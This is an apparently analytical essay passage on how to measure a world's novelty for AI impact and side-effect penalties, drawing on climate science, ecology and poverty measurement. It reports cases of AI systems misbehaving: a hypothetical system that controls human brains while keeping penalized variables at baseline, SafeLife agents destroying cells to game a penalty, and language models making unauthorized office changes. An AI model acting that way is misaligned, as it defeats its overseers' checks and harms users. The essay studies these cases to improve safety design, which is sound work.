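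Morreau doubts that exchange rates between features exist. If a man who resembles you gains a little weight, how much closer to your body temperature must he come to be as similar to you as before? Morreau thinks this question has no answer, not even a rough one. Kroedel and Huber think the answer is only vague, like the number of hairs that separates a bald man from one who isn't. If the man was much hotter than you and gained one kilogram, cooling slightly would make up for it, but if he gained 100 kilograms, the same cooling clearly wouldn't.

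The purpose of a comparison can partly settle how to weigh its features. A hiring department has reasons to value a book at more than two articles, but nobody has a reason to trade kilograms against degrees. Morreau allows that people may set exchange rates between features to suit themselves. For example, car enthusiasts may decide how many original parts a rebuilt car needs to count as the one James Dean crashed. He objects only to letting deep questions, such as what could have happened to you, depend on such decisions. A safety rule is more like the car case, since designers can set its exchange rates openly and revise them.

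### The temperature of Venus

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, describes a distance of this kind. He suggests listing a huge number of variables, such as stock prices, air pressure and the odds of films winning Oscars, and penalizing an AI system for large deviations from a baseline world. In its simplest form the distance is

*d* = *w*₁|*x*₁ − *b*₁| + *w*₂|*x*₂ − *b*₂| + …,

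where *x* is the value of a variable in the actual world, *b* is its value in the baseline world and *w* is its weight.

One of Armstrong's variables is the average surface temperature of Venus. Suppose it rises by one degree while an AI system is working on a cure for cancer. If the penalty exists to prevent harmful side effects, the variable should have almost no weight, because people would gladly accept the change in exchange for the cure. But if the penalty exists to keep the system's overall impact low, the variable should weigh more than almost any on Earth. Only an immensely powerful system could warm a distant planet, so the change would mean that containment has failed.

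A third purpose of measuring familiarity is to find out whether people can still judge the world they are in. The temperature of Venus would probably get little weight here too, since few human judgments depend on it. But a change in how children are raised could get a lot of weight, even if it harmed nobody and took little power to bring about.

These differences support the view that choosing variables is a value judgment. A list of side effects has to include things like human survival and happiness because people care about them. Leaving a feature out is also a decision. If the list omits whether people can practice their religion, an AI system can change that by any amount without adding to the distance. The weights set how much change in one part of life is as serious as a given change in another, and they can't be derived from logic or physics.

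The low-impact weights are a partial exception, because how much power it takes to warm Venus is a factual question, and people with very different values could agree on the answer. Facts about what people care about could also guide a measure of familiarity, but someone must first decide that those concerns should determine the list of features, and whose concerns count.

The measure can still help protect against getting values wrong even though designers must make value judgments to build it, because those judgments are easier than deciding how good or bad a change would be. A designer can put child mortality on the list knowing only that it matters, without saying how much a lower rate is worth, or even that lower is better.

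Even a long list of features can omit what matters most. Armstrong imagines a system that takes control of every human brain. The system incurs a small penalty for a few variables, such as the metal in people's heads, but it can then direct everyone's behavior to keep all the other variables, including incomes, life expectancy and film awards, near the baseline.

### Features that machines learn

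Machine-learning researchers have tried letting a system learn its own features. Much of this work concerns curious agents, which earn a reward for reaching situations that are new to them. A cautious agent would avoid such situations, but it would also need a way to measure novelty.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games. Each agent predicted what it would observe after its next action, and its reward was the size of its error. The researchers varied which features of the observation the agents predicted. Agents that predicted raw pixels did badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated their errors. Features from a neural network with fixed random settings did surprisingly well. Another method learned features by predicting which action the agent had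 taken, given its observations before and after. These features tend to capture what the agent can control and may omit important things that it can't. They beat the random features in 55% of the Atari games.

The researchers then put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Even a perfect model can't predict a random picture, so the agent kept getting a reward from the television. This is the "noisy TV" problem, and it occurred with both the random and the learned features.

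A measure of familiarity based on prediction error would have the opposite flaw, because it would rate every random picture on the television as unfamiliar. An AI system instructed to keep the world familiar would then have a reason to switch off the television, and perhaps to restrict anything else it found hard to predict, including people.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and an early remedy to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The remedy was to reward the agent when its prediction errors shrink with experience. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) develops this idea. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large the error would have been before the first network's latest update. The agent's reward is the reduction in error. Predictions of static on a screen don't improve,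 so the agent soon gets no reward for watching it. In tests with added noise, agents trained this way explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents using earlier methods.

Learning progress is more useful for guiding curiosity than for deciding when to be cautious. It is zero when a system already understands a situation, but also when the system can't learn anything from it, so a world that no one could ever understand would get the same score as a familiar one.

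Another approach is to call a case novel if few past cases lie near it. Statisticians express this as density, the share of cases per unit of feature space. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that such scores depend on how the data are encoded, even with unlimited data and a perfect model. Stretching part of a feature's scale spreads out the cases there and lowers their density, and compressing it does the reverse.

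The scale used to measure income can change which societies look novel. Suppose 10% of past societies had average incomes between $1,000 and $2,000, and 20% had average incomes between $40,000 and $80,000. The lower range has 20 times as many societies per dollar because it is much narrower, so the richer societies look more novel. But economists often use a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling has the same length. Each range covers one doubling, so on this scale the higher range is twice as dense and the poorer societies look more novel.

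Le Lan and Dinh show that, for continuous features, a reversible encoding can give every case any chosen density. With two or more features, an encoding can swap the densities of a normal case and a strange one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Learned features have the same problem, even if they contain only relevant information and each one corresponds to something meaningful. The argument is the same as Miller's, but uses continuous quantities instead of hot and cold.

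One proposed partial remedy is to divide the density of ordinary cases by the density of a background distribution that represents abnormal ones. Re-encoding changes both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But someone has to specify the background, which for world states means saying in advance what strange worlds are like and how common each kind would be.

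## Single variables and their combinations

People in Japan live to about 84 on average, and women in Niger have about six children each, but no country combines the two. A measure that checks life expectancy and birth rates separately would classify such a country as familiar, because each figure lies within its known range. The combination is unfamiliar because birth rates tend to be low where lives are long, and a measure can detect this only by considering both variables together. Among rich countries, Israel comes closest to breaking the pattern, with a life expectancy of about 83 and nearly three children per woman.

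The answer here also depends on the reference set. Long lives combined with very large families would be new for a country, but at least one community already has both. Ultra-Orthodox women in Israel have more than six children on average, and people in their communities live about as long as other Israelis.

### Range novelty and combination novelty

Ecologists face the same problem when they predict where a species could live. They fit a model to the climate of places where the species already occurs, then apply it to other regions or future climates. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, distinguish two ways the new conditions can differ from the old ones. In range novelty, at least one feature lies outside its range in the reference set. In combination novelty, every feature lies within its range, but the reference set does not contain that combination of features.

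One example is an Australian shrub that people have introduced to other countries. Worldwide, 10,785 points had every climate feature within the range of the reference data, but at 6,617 of them (61%) the features departed from their usual correlations. Checking the features one at a time would have missed these departures.

Mesgaran and colleagues built a tool called ExDet, short for "extrapolation detection", that scores the two kinds of novelty separately. It first compares each feature with its known range. A feature within the range scores zero, and one outside it gets a negative score whose size is the distance past the nearer end divided by the range's width. If known average incomes run from $1,000 to $101,000, an average income of $151,000 scores −0.5.

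ExDet then adds up the scores. The manual for *r.exdet*, which implements ExDet in the mapping software GRASS, contrasts this with an older measure, MESS, which keeps only the worst score. A world that scored −0.1 on each of 20 features would get −0.1 from MESS and −2 from ExDet.

If every feature is within its range, ExDet checks for a new combination of values. It takes the squared Mahalanobis distance between the new case and the average of the reference set, and divides it by the largest such value in the reference set. A result above 1 means that the new case is farther from the average than any reference case. The tool also identifies the feature most responsible. For a new combination, this is the feature whose removal would shrink the distance most. A designer could use this to find out why a measure had rejected a world.

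### How the Mahalanobis distance works

The general formula is

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

where *x* is the list of feature values in the new case and *μ* is the list of their averages in the reference set. *S* is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair moves together. With only two features, each measured in standard deviations from its average, the formula becomes

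*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*r z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *r*²),

where *r* is the correlation between them.

Over most land, hot summers tend to be dry, because rain cools the ground as it evaporates and clouds block sunlight. Mahony and Cannon (2018), in *Wetter summers can intensify departures from natural variability in a warming climate*, give a correlation of −0.7 between summer temperature and rainfall in Newcastle, Australia. Suppose a summer there is 1.5 standard deviations hotter than average and 1.5 wetter. Then *D*² is (2.25 + 3.15 + 2.25) / 0.51, or 15, and *D* is about 3.9. If the summer is just as hot but 1.5 standard deviations drier than average, the middle term changes sign and *D* is about 1.6.

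We can check this by adding the two features. Heat and rain tend to offset each other in Newcastle, so their sum varies little from summer to summer, with a standard deviation of about 0.77. In the hot, wet summer the sum is 3, which is 3.9 standard deviations from its average. This also shows that the line between the two kinds of novelty depends on which features are listed. If a designer had listed "heat plus rain" as a feature, the hot, wet summer could have counted as outside a known range instead of as a new combination.

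A distance of 3.9 is less unusual with two features than with one, because distances grow as features are added. For a single feature that follows a bell curve, 68% of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average. For two such features, only 39% lie within a distance of 1. *A closer look at novel climates* (Mahony, Cannon and colleagues, 2017) introduced a correction called sigma dissimilarity. It finds how rarely the reference conditions would produce a case at least as far out, then gives the number of standard deviations that would be equally rare for a single feature. Two sigma corresponds to a distance of 2 with one feature, about 2.5 with two and about 4 with eight.

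| Summer | Correlation | Distance | Sigma | Frequency of summers at least as far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hotter, 1.5 wetter | −0.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 | one in 1,800 |
| 1.5 hotter, 1.5 drier | −0.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 | one in 4 |
| 1.5 hotter, 1.5 wetter | 0 | 2.1 | 1.6 | one in 10 |

A deviation of 1.5 in one feature occurs in about one summer in seven, so neither the heat nor the rain would attract attention by itself.

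### Joint departures in the climate

Mahony and Cannon used six climate models to project how often joint measures would matter. For each place, they counted the years in each 30-year period that were more than 2 sigma from natural conditions, meaning those the models produce without human influence. They did this for summer temperature and rainfall together and for each alone. In a stable climate, fewer than 5% of years would be that far out. On 23% of the land, averaged across the models, the joint count at some point exceeded the higher of the single counts by more than six years in 30. The share was 9% in one model and 34% in another.

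Large differences appeared only where the correlation between temperature and rainfall was stronger than −0.5. They also depended on the direction of change. A joint measure usually adds little where summers become hotter and drier, because that follows the usual pattern, but hotter and wetter summers depart from it. Changes in rainfall are usually small compared with its natural variation, but they help determine how unfamiliar the combination is. The models disagree about future rainfall, which is one reason their results differ so much.

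These combinations can have effects that neither feature would have alone. Mosquitoes that carry malaria need both warmth and standing water, and outbreaks of a fungal disease in pine plantations have followed unusually warm, wet conditions in many regions. Mahony and Cannon suggest that pests and diseases may respond to warmer, wetter conditions much more strongly than people would expect from past hot years or past wet years.

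Climate observations also show joint measures rising faster than single-variable ones. Abatzoglou, Dobrowski and Parks (2020), in *Multivariate climate departures have outpaced univariate changes across global lands*, compared each year from 1958 to 2017 with the period 1958–1987. They used four features: the temperature of the warmest month, the temperature of the coldest month, the amount of water that evaporated from soil and plants, and how much more the air could have taken up. The typical joint departure grew by 0.78 sigma over the 60 years, nearly three times as much as departures in single features. About 5% of the world's land was beyond 2 sigma in the baseline period, and about 30% in the study's last decade.

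Some of this growth occurs because variables stop following their usual correlations. Evaporation and the water shortfall usually move in opposite directions, yet both rose on 46% of the land. A joint measure can also grow faster because it adds up several modest changes. Summer highs and winter lows are only weakly correlated outside the tropics, so when both rise, each adds to the joint distance.

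Part of the growth is also an artifact of the method. When Abatzoglou and colleagues applied the same measure to a simulated climate with no human influence, joint departures still rose by an average of 0.24 sigma over 60 years, less than a third of the observed rise. Thirty years of data don't capture all the ways a stable climate can vary, so later years tend to look a little stranger than they are. For the same reason, a measure for a society with only a few decades of good statistics would tend to overstate how unfamiliar the present had become.

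Adding a feature can also make a change look smaller. Suppose one feature moves by 2.2 standard deviations, which is past the 2-sigma mark. If we add a second, uncorrelated feature that stays at its average, the distance is still 2.2, but a distance of 2.2 in two features is equivalent to only 1.7 sigma. Mahony and Cannon found this effect where temperature and rainfall had little correlation and rainfall had no trend, so the joint count was lower than the count for temperature alone.

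### Distance from the average or from the nearest case

A Mahalanobis distance from the average works well when the known cases form a single cloud that is densest in the middle, but it can fail badly when they don't. Suppose a reference set has 50 poor countries with large families and 50 rich countries with small ones, and nothing in between. A country with middling income and family size would have a distance of zero, making it the most familiar country possible, even though no such country has ever existed.

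Measuring the distance to the nearest known case avoids this error and matches the definition of *d*(*w*) in the rule about staying within familiar conditions. But a single freak case can make everything near it count as familiar. The guide to dsmextra, a software package that runs ExDet, recommends also checking how much of the data lies nearby, because two new cases can be equally far from the edge of the known data even when one has many more known cases around it.

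Ecologists have tested nearest-case distances on 760 virtual species, whose true climate preferences are known because the researchers chose them. They trained six kinds of statistical model on a sample of locations and used them to predict how suitable the rest of the world would be for each species. The typical error was about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it fell to about 0.12 when the researchers replaced predictions for conditions far from the training data with zero.

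Most of the distance measures tested, including ExDet, gave similar improvements. The nearest-case distance usually did best, but only with a suitable threshold, which had to be stricter for species that tolerate a narrow range of conditions than for species that tolerate a wide one. If the same is true of human values, no single threshold will suit both a value that holds up in many kinds of society and one that makes sense in only a few.

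The test supports distrusting predictions about distant conditions, but its default answer of zero was usually a good guess because most of the world doesn't suit most species. An AI system that treats every distant world as bad would be similarly accurate only if most distant worlds are bad.

### With enough features, everything is new

Checking features one at a time can miss new combinations, and it can also flag ordinary years as unfamiliar. Suppose a year counts as unfamiliar if any of 100 independent features falls outside the central 95% of its past values. An ordinary year has a 95% chance of passing each check, but its chance of passing all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. About 994 years in 1,000 would therefore count as unfamiliar even if the features kept varying as they had in the past.

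Even when the full range of past values counts as familiar, a new case of the same kind will often fall outside that range on at least one feature if there are many features. With 200 reference cases, such a case has a 2 in 201 chance of setting a record high or low on a given feature. With 100 independent features, it has about a 63% chance of setting at least one record. Correlations between real features make the problem milder, but a detailed description of a society could easily have thousands of features.

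A designer could widen the ranges, but keeping false alarms to 5% of ordinary years would require a limit of about 3.5 standard deviations for each of the 100 features. A change of 3.4 standard deviations in an important feature would then not raise an alarm.

Sigma dissimilarity avoids the false alarms because it accounts for the number of features. About 5% of ordinary years exceed 2 sigma whether the list has two features or 100. But sigma dissimilarity can hide a large change in one feature, as can an average or a sum over a long list. Suppose child mortality moves by 5 standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 1.7 million years, while 99 other features vary by their usual amounts. The joint result is just under 2 sigma. A sensible measure would therefore combine a joint test with separate limits on the few features that matter most.

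A joint test also needs a lot of data. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairwise correlations to estimate from known cases. With 200 reference countries, estimation error alone would roughly double the average squared distance of an ordinary new case. With 100 countries or fewer, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the distance can't be calculated without further assumptions.

ExDet behaves differently again. The dsmextra guide uses it to compare 5,285 squares of ocean off the US East Coast with the places that ships visited in a survey of sperm whales. Only two squares were out of range with one feature, distance to the nearest underwater canyon or mountain, but 65 were with all five features. The number of new combinations, however, fell from 213 with depth, temperature and plankton growth to 45 when the other two features were added.

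At least 142 squares therefore went from unfamiliar to familiar because the measure included more features. Adding features never lowers a Mahalanobis distance, but ExDet compares each distance with the largest distance in the reference set, which grew even more. Similarly, if a reference set of societies included a country in the middle of a genocide, its extreme distance could make many other strange conditions look familiar.

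Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, reach a similar conclusion with a different test. They count a new case as familiar if it lies in the convex hull of the known cases, meaning that some weighted average of them matches it exactly. They cite a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull unless the number of known points exceeds about 2^(*d*/2)/*d*. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion.

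Their experiments on photographs showed the same pattern. They described images with features from a neural network trained to recognize objects, and compared new images with about a million known ones. With 10 features, 90% of the new images were inside the hull, but with 30 features only 1% were. Even when a few underlying causes drive all the features, the number of cases needed stays low only if the features are linear functions of those causes.

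The networks are still very good at recognizing new images. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the known data doesn't indicate that a model will perform badly. The same objection applies to measures of world states. Every year is new in some respect, and people judge most years without difficulty, so novelty alone can't show that their judgment has become unreliable.

*Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that for some very smooth functions of infinitely many variables, a method can predict values a limited distance outside the region it learned from with a fairly small loss of accuracy. The loss is much greater with only one variable. But the central result requires knowing in advance how strongly the function depends on each variable. For human values, that would mean already knowing how much each feature of a world matters.

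### When the combination affects the value

Whether new combinations should worry us depends on how features contribute to a world's value. Suppose value is a sum of separate contributions,

*V* = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …,

where each *f* can be any function of its own feature. Then anyone who knows what each feature contributes can judge a new combination by adding the contributions, and it's enough for each feature to stay within its known range.

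People judge whole societies, though, and don't observe the separate contributions. Suppose they rate a society with long lives and small families at 8, and one with short lives and large families at 5. They can't tell from these two ratings how much lifespan and family size each contribute to the difference. If they also know a society with short lives and small families, and rate it at 4, then large families must add 1. A society with long lives and large families, which nobody has seen, is therefore worth 9.

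*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) gives the general rule for features with a limited number of values. We can work out a new combination's value from known ones if we can build its description by adding and subtracting known descriptions, with weights that sum to 1. Here we add the first two societies and subtract the third. The paper also reports a condition from earlier work by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma for two features. If each value is a dot, and lines connect values that have occurred together, predictions can extend to new combinations when all the dots form a single connected network. The first two societies form two separate networks, which the third connects.

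In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2022) proved that additive models of continuous features can extend to new combinations of those features under two further conditions. Each feature must keep roughly the same distribution, even if the features occur together in new ways. The covariance matrix must also be "well-conditioned", which rules out cases where some features almost determine others. Dong and Ma call their assumptions "stylized".

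The condition on the covariance matrix causes trouble where combination novelty is most striking. If long lives and small families had always gone together perfectly, any exception would be infinitely far away in Mahalanobis distance, and the past would contain no evidence of what either contributes on its own. The stronger a correlation is, the more a break in it stands out, and the less experience people have for judging the result.

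Value may not be additive. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees and mere consciousness each have little value, but that someone's awareness of a beautiful object is worth a great deal. A whole can also be worse than the sum of its parts. Pleasure is usually good, but many people think that pleasure in someone else's suffering makes things worse.

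Interactions can also come from ordinary causes. For most of history, high death rates kept large families from producing rapid growth. If each woman had six children and nearly all survived to have families of the same size, the population would roughly triple every generation and grow about 27-fold in three generations. Someone who valued long lives and large families might still object to such rapid growth.

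Keeping each variable within its known range doesn't protect us against interactions like these. Suppose the value of a world is *x* + *y* + *cxy*, where *x* and *y* have each ranged from 0 to 10, but one of them has always been 0 when the other was not. The last term has then always been 0, so no amount of data of this kind can determine *c*. If *x* and *y* both reach 10, the world is worth 20 if *c* is 0, 120 if *c* is 1, and −80 if *c* is −1.

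But a designer may not have to check every combination. Dong and Ma's result also covers sums in which each term depends on a group of features. If health interacts with lifespan but not with architecture, only combinations within each group need to be familiar. One hundred features form 4,950 pairs, but if the features fall into 20 separate groups of five, only 200 of those pairs are within a group.

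The right groups depend on how we describe the world. In the society with a poorer and a richer half, suppose each half's income adds to value separately, and an extra dollar matters less to people who have more. Value is then additive in the two incomes, but not in average income and the gap between the halves, because a wider gap does more harm when the average is low. A designer who used the average and the gap would have to check them together.

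Statisticians can sometimes predict an interaction they have never observed. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) uses data in which only one feature is active at a time, such as the effects of single drugs, to predict what happens when several are active together. In the simplest version of the model, the outcome is a curved function of a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. Because the noise is added before the curve is applied, it pushes the sum beyond the values that the features alone would produce, revealing more of the curve. The method can work out both the weights and the curve from the full spread of outcomes for each single drug.

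The method worked in tests that included real drug combinations, but it assumes that the features interact only through weighted sums of this kind, and that the part of the outcome involving interactions always rises, or always falls, as the noise increases. These are strong assumptions, and Moore's organic unities may not satisfy them. Šola and colleagues also note that one-at-a-time data may not reveal whether a model has the right number of interaction terms, and that testing its predictions on new data is a better check. For a world state, this test would require observing some of the unfamiliar combinations that the rule was supposed to prevent.

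## Averages, totals and the spread across people

An aggregate measure uses only averages or totals, such as life expectancy or average income, which each reduce millions of lives to one number. A distributional measure describes how a quantity varies from person to person. The two measures can give conflicting results even for a very simple change.

Suppose a world has ten people. Two have an income of 2 and eight have an income of 10. Anyone with an income below 3 counts as poor. The two poor people's incomes then rise to 4, and nothing else changes.

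| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 84 | 88 |
| Average income | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| Median income | 10 | 10 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 8 | 6 |
| Share of people in poverty | 20% | 0% |

The average rises by less than 5%, because it spreads the gains of two people over ten. The median, or middle income, doesn't change. Every new income lies between 2 and 10, so a check for range novelty finds nothing. But the poverty rate falls from one in five to zero.

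The poverty rate changes so much because two people crossed the poverty line. A rise from 2.9 to 3.1 would have changed the rate by the same amount, and a rise from 2 to 2.9 would not have changed it at all. If the poverty line were 5, the original change would leave the rate at 20%. A designer who includes the poverty rate should therefore have a reason for where the line is set, such as that it marks the income at which a family can afford enough food.

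### One life, the average and the whole distribution

A designer can look for novelty in each person's life, in the population's average, or in the whole distribution. The first option compares each person's circumstances with those of people in the reference set. If that set contains only the ten people as they were, an income of 4 is new and lies 2 away from the nearest known income. A larger set would probably include someone with an income of 4. The world's score could then be the largest distance for any person, or the share of people whose distance exceeds the threshold.

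An average can stay the same while some people lead lives that nobody has led before. A society's life expectancy is 80 if everyone lives to 80, but also if half the people die at 10 and the other half live to 150. A measure based on life expectancy would treat these two societies as identical, even though the longest documented life, that of Jeanne Calment in France, lasted 122 years.

A population can also be unfamiliar as a whole even when each person's life is familiar. For example, billions of people have grown up as boys, but no country has ever had 19 boys for every girl. The nearest known case may be gold-rush California, where more than nine in ten residents were male in 1850, though most of them had grown up in ordinary places elsewhere.

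A single-life check could detect this if the description of each life included its surroundings, since few men have lived where women are so rare. But if a designer keeps adding surroundings, each description will eventually cover the whole world, and every life will count as new.

### When everyone has what some people have now

A person's surroundings matter because people's circumstances affect one another. *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, by Alkire, Foster and colleagues, gives the example of a child whose malnutrition also makes her mother's life worse. Because of such effects, a familiar advantage can work quite differently once everyone in a society has it.

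Some people already live to 100. Suppose everyone did, and that everyone worked from age 20 to 65 and the number of births stayed constant. Each life would contain 45 years of work and 35 of retirement, so there would be about 1.3 workers for each retired person, compared with three if everyone lived to 80. Today's centenarians know what it is like to be 100, but they have never lived in a society where everyone reaches that age.

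Effects of scale can be good or bad. A measles vaccine protects the child who gets it, and once about 95% of people are immune, the disease stops spreading and even unvaccinated children are fairly safe. A university degree helps its holder get a job partly because other applicants don't have one, so it may help less when everyone has one.

These effects often appear suddenly, while most measures change in proportion to the number of people affected. Raising vaccination from 50% to 60% reaches as many people as raising it from 90% to 100%, but only the second step is likely to stop measles. A designer could account for this by adding the consequence as a separate feature, such as whether measles is spreading or the number of workers per retired person.

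Trials on whole communities also provide better evidence than trials on scattered individuals. If a trial gives money to every household in a village, researchers can see what happens to local prices, which they might miss if they paid one household in each of a hundred villages. Even then, they won't learn what would happen if the whole country received the money.

### The earth mover's distance

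To compare whole distributions, we can think of each one as a pile of earth. The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the least work that would turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels. For two groups of *n* people with incomes, we can line up each group from poorest to richest and compare the people in matching places:

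*W* = (|*x*₁ − *y*₁| + |*x*₂ − *y*₂| + … + |*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ|) / *n*,

where the *x*s are the old incomes in order and the *y*s are the new ones. In the world of ten people, two incomes move by 2 and eight don't move, so the distance is (2 + 2) / 10, or 0.4.

The distance equals the change in the average here because nobody's income fell. Suppose the eight richer people had paid for the increase by giving up 0.5 each. The average would have stayed at 8.4, but the distance would have been (2 × 2 + 8 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.8. The earth mover's distance is never smaller than the change in the average, and it is often larger. The distance is 70 years between the society where everyone lives to 80 and the one where half die at 10 and half live to 150.

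Even so, 0.4 is a small distance in a world where the average income is 8.4. Unlike the poverty rate, the earth mover's distance gives no special weight to the end of poverty, so a rise from 2 to 4 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 12. A designer who thinks extra income changes a poor person's life more could count doublings of income instead. Raising two people from 2 to 4 would then give a distance of 0.2, and raising two from 10 to 12 would give only about 0.05.

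Climate scientists use the earth mover's distance to check climate models against observations. *Ranking IPCC Models Using the Wasserstein Distance* (2020) contrasts it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common way to compare distributions. The divergence from *A* to *B* can differ from the divergence from *B* to *A*, and the divergence from *A* to *C* can exceed the sum of those from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C*. The inequality that relates distance from past experience to distance from the no-action baseline would therefore fail if distance were measured this way. The divergence also does not measure how far people move. In the ten-person world it is infinite because nobody had an income of 4 before, and it would still be infinite if the two incomes had risen only to 2.01.

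*What Will the European Climate Look Like in the Future?* (Bulut, Vrac and de Noblet-Ducoudré, 2025) was the first study to use the earth mover's distance to find climate analogs, places whose present climate resembles another place's future one. It compared this measure with the Mahalanobis distance and straight-line distance. The distributions in the study describe seasonal temperatures and rainfall over 30-year periods, not differences between people, but comparing whole distributions has a similar advantage in both cases. It can distinguish a place with steady rain from one that alternates between drought and flood, even if their average rainfall is the same. It also accounts for how temperature and rainfall vary together.

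As Europe warms, the best analogs become poorer matches and lie farther away. In an earlier analysis, *Climate Analogs Analysis over Europe* (2023), the same researchers found that most of the continent's analogs lie to the south, while those for the Balkans lie to the east.

The earth mover's distance usually compares shares of a population, so it can miss a change in the population's size. If half the people in every income group died, the distribution of income and the average would stay the same, but total income would fall by half. A designer therefore needs to include the number of people as well, or increase the distance for each person added or removed.

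### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) used an earth mover's distance with such a charge to score the side effects of AI systems. SafeLife is a test environment based on the Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. An AI agent moves around the grid, adding and removing cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells, and then heads for an exit. The grid also contains green patterns, many of them fragile, that don't affect the agent's reward. SafeLife tests whether the agent leaves these patterns intact without being told to.

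The side-effect score compares the grid with a no-action baseline. Some grids contain sources that create yellow cells at random, so even two runs without the agent would differ. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore recorded 1,000 successive states after the agent finished, both with and without its actions, and calculated how often each square held each type of cell. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of frequencies. Moving a cell by one square counts as about 0.2, and by five squares about 0.76. The value levels off at 1, which is also the value for creating or destroying a cell.

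On grids without random sources, agents trained only to earn points for building patterns scored 48% of the possible points and did 35% of the possible damage to green patterns. Training with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state reduced damage to 21% and the score to 42% when the penalty had a weight of 1. At a weight of 2, damage fell to 13% and the score to 27%.

The penalty did much worse where cells appeared at random. For agents removing red cells, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised damage to the yellow patterns from 9%, about what chance would produce, to 91%. The agents were destroying new cells to keep the grid in its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues found the same fault with a starting-state baseline when their system took the sushi off the conveyor belt. The fault showed up in the SafeLife score because the score used a no-action baseline, unlike the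 penalty.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a different penalty on four SafeLife tasks, one that discouraged actions that changed how well the agent could pursue another, randomly generated goal. The idea is that damage tends to affect many goals at once, so protecting one goal may protect others, including what people want. Agents with this penalty caused 28% to about 75% of the side effects of ordinary agents, depending on the task, and earned less reward on only one of the four. The simple penalty prevented more damage on some of the tasks without random sources, but its agents earned less reward. On the task with random sources, they usually earned none.

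*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that could work across tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on office work involving email, calendars and support tickets. It counted changes that the user had not authorized, such as canceling a whole series of meetings when the user asked to cancel one. Unauthorized changes occurred in 15% of runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 26% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Counting changes avoids having to choose a distance measure, but it requires a list of permitted changes for every task, and nobody could write such a list for a whole world. A count also doesn't show how serious each change is.

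### Deprivations that fall on the same person

A distribution of income describes only one feature of people's lives. Measuring the distribution of each feature separately may still not show how the features combine in particular lives. Alkire and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of four people and four basic needs. In one group, each person lacks a different one of the four. In the other, one person lacks all four and the other three lack none. In both groups, 25% of people lack each one, so statistics that cover one need at a time are the same.

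The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a method that can tell these groups apart, which their *Counting and multidimensional poverty measurement* (2011) introduced. *The Alkire-Foster Counting Methodology* explains it step by step. For each need, researchers set a cutoff below which a person counts as deprived. They give each need a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and add up the weights of everything a person lacks. A poverty cutoff then determines how high this total must be for the person to count as poor. The final measure is

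*M* = *H* × *A*,

where *H* is the share of people who are poor and *A* is the average total among them.

Suppose the four needs have equal weights and the poverty cutoff is one half. In the group where everyone lacks one thing, each person's total is 0.25, so nobody is poor and *M* is 0. In the other group, one person in four is poor with a total of 1, so *M* is 0.25. If we lower the cutoff to 0.25, all four people in the first group count as poor, with an average total of 0.25, so *M* is 0.25 in both groups. *M* therefore distinguishes the groups only if the cutoff is above 0.25, although *H* and *A* differ even at the lower cutoff.

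The overlap can be large in practice. Alkire and Robles (2016), in *Measuring Multidimensional Poverty*, used household surveys from 101 developing countries. About 14% of people lived in a household where nobody had completed five years of school, and about 15% in one where a school-aged child wasn't attending. 5% of people lived in households with both problems, about two and a half times what we would expect if the two were unrelated. The overlap can't be worked out from the two separate percentages, which are compatible with anything from no overlap to almost complete overlap.

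The method needs data on every feature for the same people. The United Nations' global poverty index uses this method, and UNDP (2025) notes that all of a country's indicators must come from the same survey. Decerf, Ferrando and Menyhert (2025) point out that surveys often collect information on income and health separately, so researchers can't see who lacks both.

Permanyer and Riffe, in *Multidimensional poverty measurement*, object that simple counting ignores how deprivations interact. Each deprivation adds the same amount to a person's total, whatever else that person lacks. But dirty water may be far more dangerous to a family that also lacks the fuel to boil it.

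The same method could count unfamiliar features instead of deprivations. Suppose a world has 1,000 people, and each of ten features is unfamiliar for 1% of them. There might be 100 people with one unfamiliar feature each, or ten people with all ten. Most of us could probably form an opinion about the lives of the 100, but we might have no idea what to think about the lives of the ten. A cutoff of, say, five features would pick out only the ten.

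### Who holds which place

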